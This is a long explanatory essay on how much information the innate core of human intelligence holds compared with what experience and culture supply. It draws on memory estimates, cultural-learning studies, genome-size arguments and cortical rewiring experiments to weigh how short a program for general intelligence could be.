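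Their total could be from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. The best guess is equivalent to about 1,900 bits a day for eighteen years. It is also close to 10⁷ bits, Carmack's estimate of the size of the whole core. If he is right, a person's knowledge of English contains about as much information as the program that learned it.

The figure for syntax is so small because it counts only choices between options. A learner needs one bit to choose between two ways of grouping three words, but must already be able to represent groups within groups, and the 697-bit figure doesn't include the bits needed for that ability. The ability may take little code, since Simon's lists of lists would provide it and are useful for much else. Mollica and Piantadosi think that any inborn knowledge specific to language most likely helps with word meanings, which account for nearly all the bits. They add that nobody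 has a workable theory of how children learn meanings, so the learning rule for the largest item in the table is unknown.

Eliashberg (2009), in *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set*, argues for a much wider gap between core and experience. He expects a full description of an untrained human brain to take megabytes, and a description of the same brain after twenty years to take terabytes. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, thousands of times Landauer's figure, which covers only what people could show they remembered. Eliashberg did not measure these sizes. He believes that the brain must keep its raw experience more or less complete, because no learning rule can determine in advance which details will matter.

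Brains may have room for both amounts. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an upper limit on storage of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, based on about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with about five bits each. Landauer suspected that this spare hardware makes people so flexible at retrieving facts.

The same paper reports an estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye produce about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second, while typing, reading and other behaviour run at only about ten bits a second. Over twenty years of waking life, the cones of one eye would produce more than 10¹⁷ bits, at least a hundred million times Landauer's estimate of what an adult retains. Much of the raw signal is redundant, but a learner still has to reduce it drastically. The environment therefore supplies a huge amount of material for the core to sort, rather than dictating the contents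 of a mind, and a core with a bad sorting rule could get nothing useful from it.

If the core is 10⁷ bits and Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memories is right, experience supplies about a hundred times as much information as the core. This ratio is not evidence that the core is small, because calculating it requires assuming a small core. Eliashberg puts the whole human genome at about 700 megabytes, or 5.6 × 10⁹ bits. If building an untrained brain took all of that, the core would be several times larger than Landauer's estimate.

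### Knowledge from other people

Much of what people know came from somebody else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to know-how built up over many generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied the local practice of eating a fern called nardoo, but apparently missed some of the steps for preparing it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Henrich thinks eating it badly prepared helped kill them.

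Another of his cases comes closer to an experiment. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors lost the kayak, the bow and the fishing spear. They had the same brains as their grandparents, lived on the same coast and badly needed these tools, but did not reinvent them. Around the 1860s, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make the tools again.

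Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, went further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that culture passes on ways of thinking as well as facts and techniques. She uses reading as her model. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a brain region for reading, but literate people develop a patch of visual cortex that responds to print, in much the same place in each person. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking develop in a similar way. In her account, genes provide a "starter kit", which includes a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the general learning processes that other animals have.

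This is close to a psychological version of the minimal-code claim. Many psychologists reject it, partly because in experiments infants seem to know things before they could have learned them.

Number words are a better-tested example. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Pirahã adults could lay out the same number of balloons as spools of thread when they could see the spools. When they had to remember the number, they made mistakes, especially with larger numbers. Frank and colleagues concluded that people don't need number words to understand that two groups match exactly, but do need them to keep track of the number.

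The Pirahã may simply have little use for exact numbers. But in 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated in gestures of their own. Although they had jobs, handled money and lived among people who counted, they could not reliably match groups of more than three. Living in a society that uses numbers was not enough, because they had never learned to count.

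*Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact on the brain* takes the moderate view that language influences thinking about number, time and colour but does not determine it. *Understanding others' preferences* lists visual perception, spatial memory and numerical skills among the abilities that differ substantially between human populations.

Schools provide much larger samples. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The answer depended on the method:

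- Comparing people who had the same test score earlier in life but then stayed at school for different lengths of time gave about one point a year.
- Changes in the law, such as a higher school-leaving age, gave about two.
- Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school gave about five.

The last two methods give more convincing evidence of cause and effect, because neither the pupils nor their parents chose the law or the cut-off date. The studies measure the effect of one more year of school in a society already full of teachers, books and educated parents. Multiplying three points by twelve years therefore doesn't show that school provides 36 points of a person's intelligence. An IQ score also compares a person with others, nearly all of whom went to school, and the scale has no true zero.

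### Raising an ape as a child

To compare the effects of the core and the environment fairly, an experiment should change one and keep the other the same. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee about seven and a half months old, and raised her with their ten-month-old son Donald. For nine months they dressed, fed, cuddled and talked to both in the same way and tested them regularly.

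At first, Gua was ahead of Donald in using a spoon and responding to spoken requests. By the end, Donald had overtaken her at understanding words, and Gua had never spoken one. Donald copied Gua more than she copied him, and he picked up her bark for food.

The Kelloggs studied only one ape and one boy, and stopped while both were still infants. Chimpanzees also have poor control over their voices, so Gua's failure to speak does not prove that she had nothing to say. Later researchers avoided this problem by teaching apes signs. The chimpanzee Washoe learned more than a hundred. But in 1979 Herbert Terrace analysed the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that his strings of signs did not develop into sentences as a child's do. A chimpanzee raised in a human home can learn more than it would in the wild, but it does not develop a human mind.

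In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged two and a half to see where children do better than apes. On tests about the physical world, such as finding hidden food, judging amounts and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues saw no support in these results for the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They thought that people have evolved special skills for learning from others and use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities.

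This would support the minimal-code claim, because it suggests that a modest change, aimed at social learning, was enough to let children use all of their culture's knowledge. But the children had already had two and a half years of human upbringing, and the testers were human, which may have made the social tests easier for them. The tests may also be crude. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them overall as the apes. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes newer experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where another individual wrongly believed an object to be, a skill researchers had once thought only humans had.

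Apes and humans differ in what they copy, and this may matter a great deal. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, apes watching somebody use a tool attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions that produced it. The apes' approach is sensible for most purposes, but a learner who skips steps that look pointless when preparing nardoo may be poisoned, because nobody can see why each step matters. However, according to the same paper, studies of children's tool use have included few children outside Western industrial societies.

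### Taking away the environment

The opposite test is to keep the human core and change the upbringing. Romania had large numbers of young children in state institutions, where they got food and shelter but little attention. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, American researchers randomly assigned 136 of these children, half to foster families and half to whatever care they would otherwise have had. The children were about six months to two and a half years old at the start. Random assignment matters because families might otherwise have picked the brightest children.

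Charles Nelson and colleagues published the first cognitive results in 2007. They also tested local children who had never lived in an institution:

| Average score | Assigned to usual care | Assigned to foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 3½ (development test) | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| Age 4½ (IQ) | 73 | 81 | 109 |

Foster care therefore raised scores by about eight or nine points. Children who moved early gained most. At three and a half, those who moved before eighteen months averaged 94, compared with about 80 for those who moved after two. The gap between either randomly assigned group and the children in the third column, who had never lived in an institution, is harder to interpret, because the children in that column were not randomly assigned and may have differed in genes, health or their mothers' pregnancies.

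The trial leaves little doubt that human intelligence depends on having attentive people around early in life. But even the children who had the worst start in the institutions learned far more, and far faster, than Gua could have. They came out well ahead of her in language and reasoning, although the Kelloggs had raised her in a much richer environment.

### Children who made a language

In the cases so far, culture had something that the learners lacked, but deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language that their culture had not given them. Before the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans mostly lived apart from one another, and each used a few gestures with their own family. Then the government opened schools for deaf children in Managua, which brought together hundreds of pupils within several years. The teachers taught Spanish and lip-reading, without much success, but the children signed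 to one another in the playground and on the bus.

The first pupils pooled their home gestures into a shared system. Younger children learned that system from them and made it more regular, and it became Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek published a test of how it had changed. They asked thirty deaf signers, ten from each of three successive waves of pupils, to retell a cartoon, and recorded the hand gestures of ten hearing Nicaraguans telling the same story in Spanish. To show something rolling down a hill, the hearing speakers made a single movement that combined rolling and descending. The oldest signers usually did the same. The younger ones mostly made one sign for rolling and then another for going down.

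The younger signers' version looks less like the event, but it has parts that signers can reuse in other sentences, as English speakers reuse "roll" and "down". Most of the signing the younger children saw did not split the movement up. The children introduced the split as they learned the language, and the older signers, by then adults, mostly did not adopt it.

So some of the structure of a human language can come from learners, but it is still unclear what in the learners produced it. Linguists who believe in inborn grammar see the Nicaraguan children as strong evidence for it. Long before the test, Simon had accepted that children need built-in machinery to learn a language, but pointed out that the same machinery might serve other kinds of thinking too. Laboratory experiments give this some support. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated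 Learning*, people tried to memorise strings of letters, and whatever each person recalled became the next person's material. Down the chain, without anyone planning it, the strings became easier to remember and more of them shared the same parts. People's limited memory for sequences, which holds only about four to seven unrelated items, favoured strings with reusable pieces.

The children may also have added little information. If Mollica and Piantadosi are roughly right, all of English syntax comes to about 700 bits, and the rest of the 12.5 million bits is mostly vocabulary that each child learns from other people. A few hundred bits from the core, whether from inborn grammar or as a side effect of short memories, can therefore greatly change how a language works while adding almost nothing to its size.

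The language that the older Nicaraguans had made also helped the younger ones understand other people's beliefs. In a small study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave signers a story test that required recognizing a character's false belief. The oldest signers, who were adults with jobs and friends but had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than the younger ones. Two years later, the oldest signers had learned more of those signs and did better. Heyes's theory predicts this, since they had normal brains and plenty of social experience but had lacked one cultural tool.

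### The first culture

If people get most of their abilities from culture, somebody must have created the first culture without an earlier one to learn from. The usual answer is that each generation had to invent only a little. An ape that can learn a little from its neighbours passes on a slightly better way to crack a nut, and the next generation starts from there. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two theories of why human brains have roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. One is that bigger brains helped individuals outwit one another. The other is that useful knowledge built up, and individuals who could learn more of it did better. This favoured bigger brains, which could then add more knowledge.

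If the second theory is right, culture helped build the core. Evolution could have moved part of what earlier humans learned into their descendants' genes, perhaps as a readiness to babble or to follow a pointing finger. Anyone who wants to leave these tendencies out of a machine has to show that it can learn them quickly from experience.

Culture is part of a child's environment, but about a hundred billion people, each with a human core, produced it by trying things out in the physical world. A child who learns long division in a few weeks receives the result of a search that took many people many centuries. If the core is short, it is short for both the child and the species, but the species needed vastly more experience and computation to reach the result. A machine that can read gets the results of that search, but a population of machines that had only rocks and trees would have to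 do much of it themselves, like experimental programs that pass skills to one another.

### Necessary or the main source?

If an ability fails when something is removed, that thing is necessary for the ability but may not be its main source. A person cannot do arithmetic without oxygen, but arithmetic does not come from oxygen. The Bucharest trial and the tests of people without number words show that parts of the environment are necessary, and Gua's case shows that something in the human core is too.

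Intelligence requires both a core and an environment, so dividing the credit between them into percentages makes no sense. The psychologist Donald Hebb is said to have compared the question to asking whether a rectangle's area owes more to its length or its width. We can still ask what causes a difference in a particular case. The difference between Donald and Gua came mainly from their cores, since they grew up in the same home. The difference between the two groups in Bucharest came from their upbringing, since they were assigned at random. The Greenland Inuit who had lost the kayak differed from their grandparents in what they had learned.

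We can also ask where the information in an adult's mind came from, which is what matters for the length of a program. The environment is very probably the main source of what people know, including nearly every word, fact and technique. It is less clearly the main source of their ability to learn these things. Some of that ability is cultural, as with counting and reading, but chimpanzees raised in rich human homes or taught a few hundred signs did not acquire it. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, so the part that chimpanzees lack may be short. But that part depends on a great deal of machinery that the two species share, and a builder starting from nothing would have to supply that too.

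## Does the size of the genome show that the core is small?

A child inherits both the machinery that humans share with chimpanzees and whatever is unique to humans through a fertilised egg. Nearly all the instructions that differ between species are in the egg's DNA, so the length of that DNA should limit how complex a newborn's brain can be. This is the main argument behind Carmack's estimate of tens of thousands of lines of code.

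DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Choosing one of four letters takes two bits. Each letter determines its partner on the opposite strand, so the second strand adds no information. One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion pairs of letters:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 775 megabytes

Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent. The two differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so listing the differences adds only about five megabytes.

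Franz starts from a slightly lower figure and points out that the genome fits on a compact disc and is much smaller than Microsoft Office. He concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple by the standards of modern software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, similarly compared the genome with Windows Vista in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He said that at least 90% of the DNA was junk and that the remaining 10% had to build the whole body as well as the brain.

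In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concluded more narrowly that the number of genes limits how many specific things evolution can have designed into the brain. One of his examples is a connection that makes a malnourished animal spend less energy keeping warm. Nothing in chemistry favours this connection over a useless one, such as one that gives the animal goosebumps, so the useful connection must take up some DNA. The genome has room for only a limited number of such connections.

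### How much of the genome builds the brain?

Thirty thousand lines of code come to about 1.2 megabytes. The genome is about 650 times larger, so its length alone would allow a core hundreds of times larger than Carmack's. Deriving his figure from the genome requires showing that most of the DNA is irrelevant to the brain.

In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, reported biochemical activity in about 80% of the genome and described that DNA as functional. But Why Evolution Is True's *DNA* (2015) notes that random stretches of DNA made by scientists produced reactions too. Comparing species gives a better test. Natural selection removes harmful mutations, so the letters that matter change more slowly than the rest. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues used this method to estimate that 8.2% of the human genome is functional.

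The rest can survive because selection is weak in small populations. According to Genome Biology (2003), selection reliably removes a slightly harmful mutation only if the harm is much greater than one divided by the effective size of the population. Large animals have small populations, so they accumulate DNA that bacteria would lose.

The share of functional DNA that concerns the brain is harder to estimate. The Human Protein Atlas, a catalogue of where the body makes each protein, lists roughly four-fifths of human genes as active in the brain, but only about 13% as markedly more active there than elsewhere. The table applies both fractions to all functional DNA, although brain genes may have more than their share of control sequences.

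| What the count includes | Megabytes | Multiple of 30,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 775 | 650 |
| Functional part (8.2%) | 64 | 53 |
| Functional part, for the 80% of genes active in the brain | 51 | 42 |
| Functional part, for the 13% of genes more active in the brain | 8 | 7 |
| Protein-coding DNA only (1.5%), with a tenth of it for intelligence | 1.2 | 1 |

Only the bottom row reaches Carmack's figure. Its percentages come from a 2008 argument by the programmer Anthony Berglas, which Franz quotes, and the one-tenth share for intelligence is a guess. The row also leaves out all the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

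That omission is serious because counting genes alone badly underestimates the instructions. Humans have about 20,000 genes but hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (June 2026). An enhancer is a stretch of DNA where several proteins gather to switch on a gene, which may be millions of letters away. The same gene can therefore do different jobs in different cells.

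However, enhancers are made of DNA, so the 775 megabytes already include them. A million enhancers, with about a hundred letters that matter in each, would come to 25 megabytes, which fits within the 64 megabytes of functional DNA. Regulation therefore rules out the bottom row as an estimate but does not raise the limit.

A brain's DNA also describes many things a programmer could leave out. It has to describe the pumps, channels and blood supply that nerve cells need, while a program runs on a computer that is already built. An artificial mind may not need hunger or a mating drive either. A core could therefore be much smaller than 8 megabytes, but the genome's length alone doesn't show that it is.

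Berglas then assumed that chimpanzees and humans differ in about 1% of their gene-coding DNA and multiplied his earlier figure by that 1% to get 11 kilobytes. Franz thinks this could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. If it is a hundred times too small, the correct figure is 1.1 megabytes, about the size of Carmack's program. But the 11 kilobytes covers only the differences between chimpanzees and humans, and programmers don't have a program equivalent to a chimpanzee to start from.

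### What if the cell contains the missing instructions?

DNA needs a cell to read it, and the resulting embryo needs a womb. Some genes also carry chemical marks that keep them switched off, and cells copy those marks when they divide. Quanta Magazine cites the biologist Adrian Woolfson, who considers information outside the genome equally important. If the cell contains a large part of the design, 775 megabytes is too low an upper limit on the design's size.

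This is the same objection as the one about software libraries, and the answer is similar. A fair count should include the interpreter, but the genome contains the instructions for most of its own interpreter, because a cell makes its proteins from its genes. In 2010 Craig Venter's team built a copy of one bacterium's genome and put it into a cell of a related species. After many divisions, that cell's descendants had the proteins encoded by the new genome.

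The egg supplies some things that DNA does not, such as existing membranes, which cells extend to make new ones. But a list of the kinds of molecule in the egg and roughly where they are would probably be enough to describe it. The exact position of every molecule is not needed, since molecules move about constantly and the egg still develops. The list should be short compared with the genome.

Animal experiments also suggest that species-specific designs are mainly in the DNA. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In 2013 Jesse Weber and colleagues crossed two of these species and traced the differences in their burrows to a few regions of the genome.

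The online discussion *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed* suggests a more exotic version of the objection, that the exact values of physical constants could encode part of the brain's design. A number with endless digits can hold any amount of information, but changing the hundredth digit of a constant would make practically no difference to chemistry, so a growing brain has no way to use digits that far out.

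The interpreter objection changes what the argument proves. The known laws of physics are short, so a program of roughly a gigabyte could contain them along with the genome and descriptions of an egg and a womb. In principle, this program could grow a newborn brain by simulating every molecule, but no computer could run it in a useful time. A practical core has to replace the chemistry with something much faster, and the genome's size doesn't limit how long that replacement might be. It could be tiny if nearly all the chemistry is irrelevant to learning, or very long if evolution relied on chemical details that are hard to imitate.

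### Does a complex brain need a complex description?

Zador calculates how much information it would take to list every connection in a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with more than a thousand connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one of 10¹¹ cells as a target takes about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and it doesn't include the strengths of the connections. Even a mouse's wiring would take about 10,000 gigabytes to list, according to *Constructive connectomics*.

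The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 nerve cells, so a table showing whether each one connects to each of the others needs 302 × 302 entries, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, about two thousand times as many. Its genome is about a thirtieth as long as ours, although we have hundreds of millions of times as many nerve cells.

In *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe (2022) argue that a long list of connections can have a short description, as a fractal does, so the gap between genome and wiring need not mean that development makes the brain far more complex than its genome. Nature and upbringing together supply only gigabytes of information, so they conclude that regular patterns dominate the brain's wiring.

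They explain the regularity by self-organisation, in which existing connections produce activity and that activity strengthens or weakens the connections. For example, fibres from the eye reach their target area in a roughly random order, then rearrange themselves until neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. One rule can produce this arrangement for any number of fibres.

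*Constructive connectomics* proposes a rule for how growing nerve fibres reach distant targets. Cells that descend from the same parent cell use similar sets of genes, so as a brain grows by cell division, gradual chemical differences form across the tissue. Fibres can follow these gradients to their targets. The genome then needs to encode only the rules for dividing and following, not a list of destinations.

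### Can development create design information?

A video game can generate an enormous landscape from a short starting number, called a seed. Critics of the genome argument say that DNA is only a seed like this, so its length is a poor guide to the complexity of the organism.

Byrnes used Minecraft, a game that generates landscapes in this way, to explain what is wrong with the objection. Suppose a player wants a useful arrangement of blocks at a particular place, and describing it takes 100 bits. The player would need to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, or 10³⁰, to find one that produces it, and writing down that seed would also take about 100 bits. The landscape contains far more detail than the seed, but the player can choose only as many bits of that detail as the seed contains.

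Byrnes makes the same argument about proteins. Working out how a protein folds takes a lot of computation, but a random gene produces a useless protein that still folds in a complicated way. Evolution had to select the genes whose proteins were useful, so the design information still has to be in the DNA.

Development also adds random variation. Identical twins have the same genome, but their brains differ in many fine details, and listing those differences would take far more than 775 megabytes. But if both twins' wiring works equally well, the differences are not part of the design.

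Learning is the exception, because it can give a brain useful information that was never in the genome. A brain can begin learning before it has any outside experience. In many mammals, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and help organise the visual system. The genome contains a rule for producing the waves and a rule for learning from them, and both can be much shorter than a description of the resulting circuits.

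### The genomic bottleneck

Zador accepts that the genome is small, but he doesn't think the brain starts as a blank learner. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. These animals have had too little experience to learn these behaviours, so Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from evolution instead of clever learning. Because the genome is far too small to list the connections responsible, evolution has to compress them into wiring rules. He calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

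Zador expects strong selection for innate skill. If two species are equally capable as adults, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth and the other has 50%, the first will normally outcompete the second because more of its young survive and breed early. Learning is worth the delay when the world changes too quickly for genes to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. Innate ability and learning often work together. Young rats form a mental map the first time they leave the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate even though each map is learned.

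Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful. A genome too small to specify each connection could force evolution to find general rules that work in more situations. He points out that our genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than forty times as long. But if most of the lungfish's extra DNA does nothing, it is weak evidence that the functional part of our genome could have grown too. That part may be harder to expand, because mutations are more likely to damage a longer set of working instructions.

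A small core can contain a lot of innate structure. Suppose the human brain had a thousand special circuits, each as large as the worm's entire nervous system. Listing every possible connection within each circuit would take about 9 × 10⁷ bits, or 11 megabytes. That would fit easily into the 64 megabytes of functional DNA but would be about nine times the size of Carmack's program. We therefore can't tell from the size of the genome whether the human core is one short learning rule or a large collection of special circuits.

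Zador thinks most of the difficulty in reaching human intelligence lies in reaching the intelligence of other animals. As far as anyone knows, human brains use no basic principles that mouse brains lack, so he suggests that AI researchers first try to match a mouse.

### Compressing a trained network

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with two neural networks. A large network, representing a brain, does a task. A small network, representing a genome, generates all the large network's weights.

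Every artificial nerve cell in the large network has its own label, a short string of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two cells and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. Throw away the large network's weights and replace them with the ones the small network generates.

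For handwritten digits, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested a newly generated large network before it had any training of its own.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% correct | 98% |
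| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | up to about 3,500 times | nearly as good as when trained | |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | | 4.9 times | nearly as good as when trained | |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers were enough to generate a network that could read digits from the start. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back, but with the compressed networks it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the experimenters increased gravity by half.

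The networks didn't become better learners in general. On the photographs, they started with higher scores but then improved at the same rate as ordinary networks. Rules for digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing categories. Rules for the photographs, however, helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although the rules contained 92 times fewer values. The experiment is therefore good evidence that evolution could compress innate skills, but weaker evidence about the general learning ability that a minimal core needs.

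The compression also falls far short of the factor of 600,000 between a human genome and a full list of connections. Larger networks might allow more compression, because doubling the number of cells adds only one binary digit to each label, and even 10¹¹ cells would need just 37 digits per label. But short labels don't guarantee that a small network can generate useful weights for so many cells. Shuvaev and colleagues also wrote the learning procedure and the layout of the large network themselves, and the compression figures don't include that code.

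### Short code can be hard to write

A short program can be complicated. Programmers can shorten code by making one piece do several jobs, which makes it harder to understand and to change without breaking something else. In 2004 a German group released *.kkrieger*, a first-person shooter that took up only 96 kilobytes because it generated its textures, scenery and sounds from compact rules when it started. A game with similar graphics would normally have taken up hundreds of megabytes, but would have been much easier to make.

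Very short programs can take experts decades to analyze. The busy beaver problem is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before stopping, when it starts with an empty memory. A machine with five internal states takes about 44 bits to describe. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody proved that this was the maximum until 2024.

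In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky similarly thought that the brain's small design probably contained many deep mathematical insights, and he guessed that researchers still lacked about ten. A megabyte of unfamiliar ideas could take far longer to write than a gigabyte of routine parts, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to write.

The genome is hard to understand for other reasons too. *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?* argues that an engineer following classic principles would use far fewer connections between genes and traits. Hundreds of genetic variants influence height, for example. Evolution kept whatever worked without selecting for readability, so the genome may be much longer than necessary and still be hard to simplify.

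Biologists have had nearly all of the human genome sequence since 2003, but nobody has yet been able to work out the brain's learning rules from it. The geneticist Wendy Bickmore told Quanta Magazine that biologists still do not know where all the enhancers are, let alone which genes each one controls.

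## Is the brain one general learner or many specialised parts?

The functional part of the human genome is large enough to specify either one short learning rule or a large collection of special circuits. To find out which the brain uses, researchers have mainly studied the cerebral cortex, a folded sheet of nerve cells, two to four millimetres thick, that forms the outside of the brain. The cortex carries out much of the processing for seeing, speaking and planning.

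### A repeated design

In 1957 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle reported that when he pushed an electrode straight down through a cat's cortex, the cells along its path mostly responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. When he moved the electrode sideways, the response changed. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the whole cortex consists of copies of one narrow column of roughly a hundred cells, and that every copy performs the same basic operation. On his account, areas of the cortex do different jobs because they receive different signals, so the area that gets signals from the eyes handles vision.

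A builder who understood the cortical column would only have to describe it once and specify the number of copies. Byrnes takes roughly this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections and has about 100 million repeating units. He notes that one brain design, without modification, produced farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. But he admits that nobody knows how the units work. Dozens of contradictory theories try to explain what their six or so layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could use it to write a simulation that does everything a cortex does.

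The cortex varies somewhat from area to area. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided it into numbered areas according to how their layers look under a microscope. The areas that control movement have almost none of the layer that receives most incoming signals in other areas. In primates, the main visual area has about twice as many cells under each square millimetre as other areas. These differences could come from different designs, or from one design with different settings, as a program can call the same routine with different numbers. Changing an area's input is a better test than looking at its layers, because it shows how much of the area's function depends on what it receives.

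### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) studied newborn ferrets, whose brains are still at an early stage of wiring. They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and it then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex through its usual connections.

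In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells respond best to similar angles. Cells for all the angles meet at points called pinwheels. Sharma and colleagues showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex. They also formed a map, but it had only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex. In two other normal ferrets, the same patterns produced no response in the auditory cortex.

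Mriganka Sur told MIT News that the rewired auditory cortex had "less graceful organization" than visual cortex. The surgery may have caused some of the disorder, and the rest may come from auditory structure that the new input could not change.

A companion experiment by Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets saw the light or heard it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the method. The researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to go left when the normal half detected a light and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light that only the rewired half could detect. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones using the rewired pathway, although their eyesight was less sharp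 than normal.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that such results don't show that the cortex is a blank learner. Seeing and hearing may need similar processing at an early stage, since both involve finding boundaries and changes in a stream of signals. The auditory cortex might then process visual signals passably even if it couldn't learn any arbitrary task.

### The universal learning machine

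Studies of blind people are harder to explain this way. Marina Bedny's *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) reviews experiments in which the visual areas of blind people responded to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations, and grammar has much less in common with vision than hearing does.

In 2000, Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, whose visual areas apparently helped her read Braille. She read it fluently until strokes damaged those areas on both sides of her brain. Afterwards she could still feel the dots but could no longer read them. This is stronger evidence than activity in a scanner, which doesn't prove that an area is doing anything useful.

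In 2015 the programmer Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is a universal learning machine. He cited the ferrets, and blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In his account, the brain starts with a set of rewards, a learning procedure, a small library of simple innate circuits and a rough structure that acts as a prior, and people learn everything else, including how to recognise faces, plan and reason.

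Cannell also suggested how uniform areas could do complicated jobs together. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, might learn to switch the connections between areas on and off. A hundred areas have 10,000 possible connections (100 × 100), so switching them on in different orders would let the same areas carry out many different procedures. He was unsure how much of this switching the real basal ganglia can do.

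Cannell attributed 99.999% of the information in an adult mind to culture. If Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits of lifetime memory is correct, that figure can't be right, because the remaining 0.001% would be 10,000 bits, or about thirty lines of code, for the learning rule, the rewards and all the innate circuits. A core of 10⁷ bits would fit Cannell's percentage only if an adult mind contained 10¹² bits.

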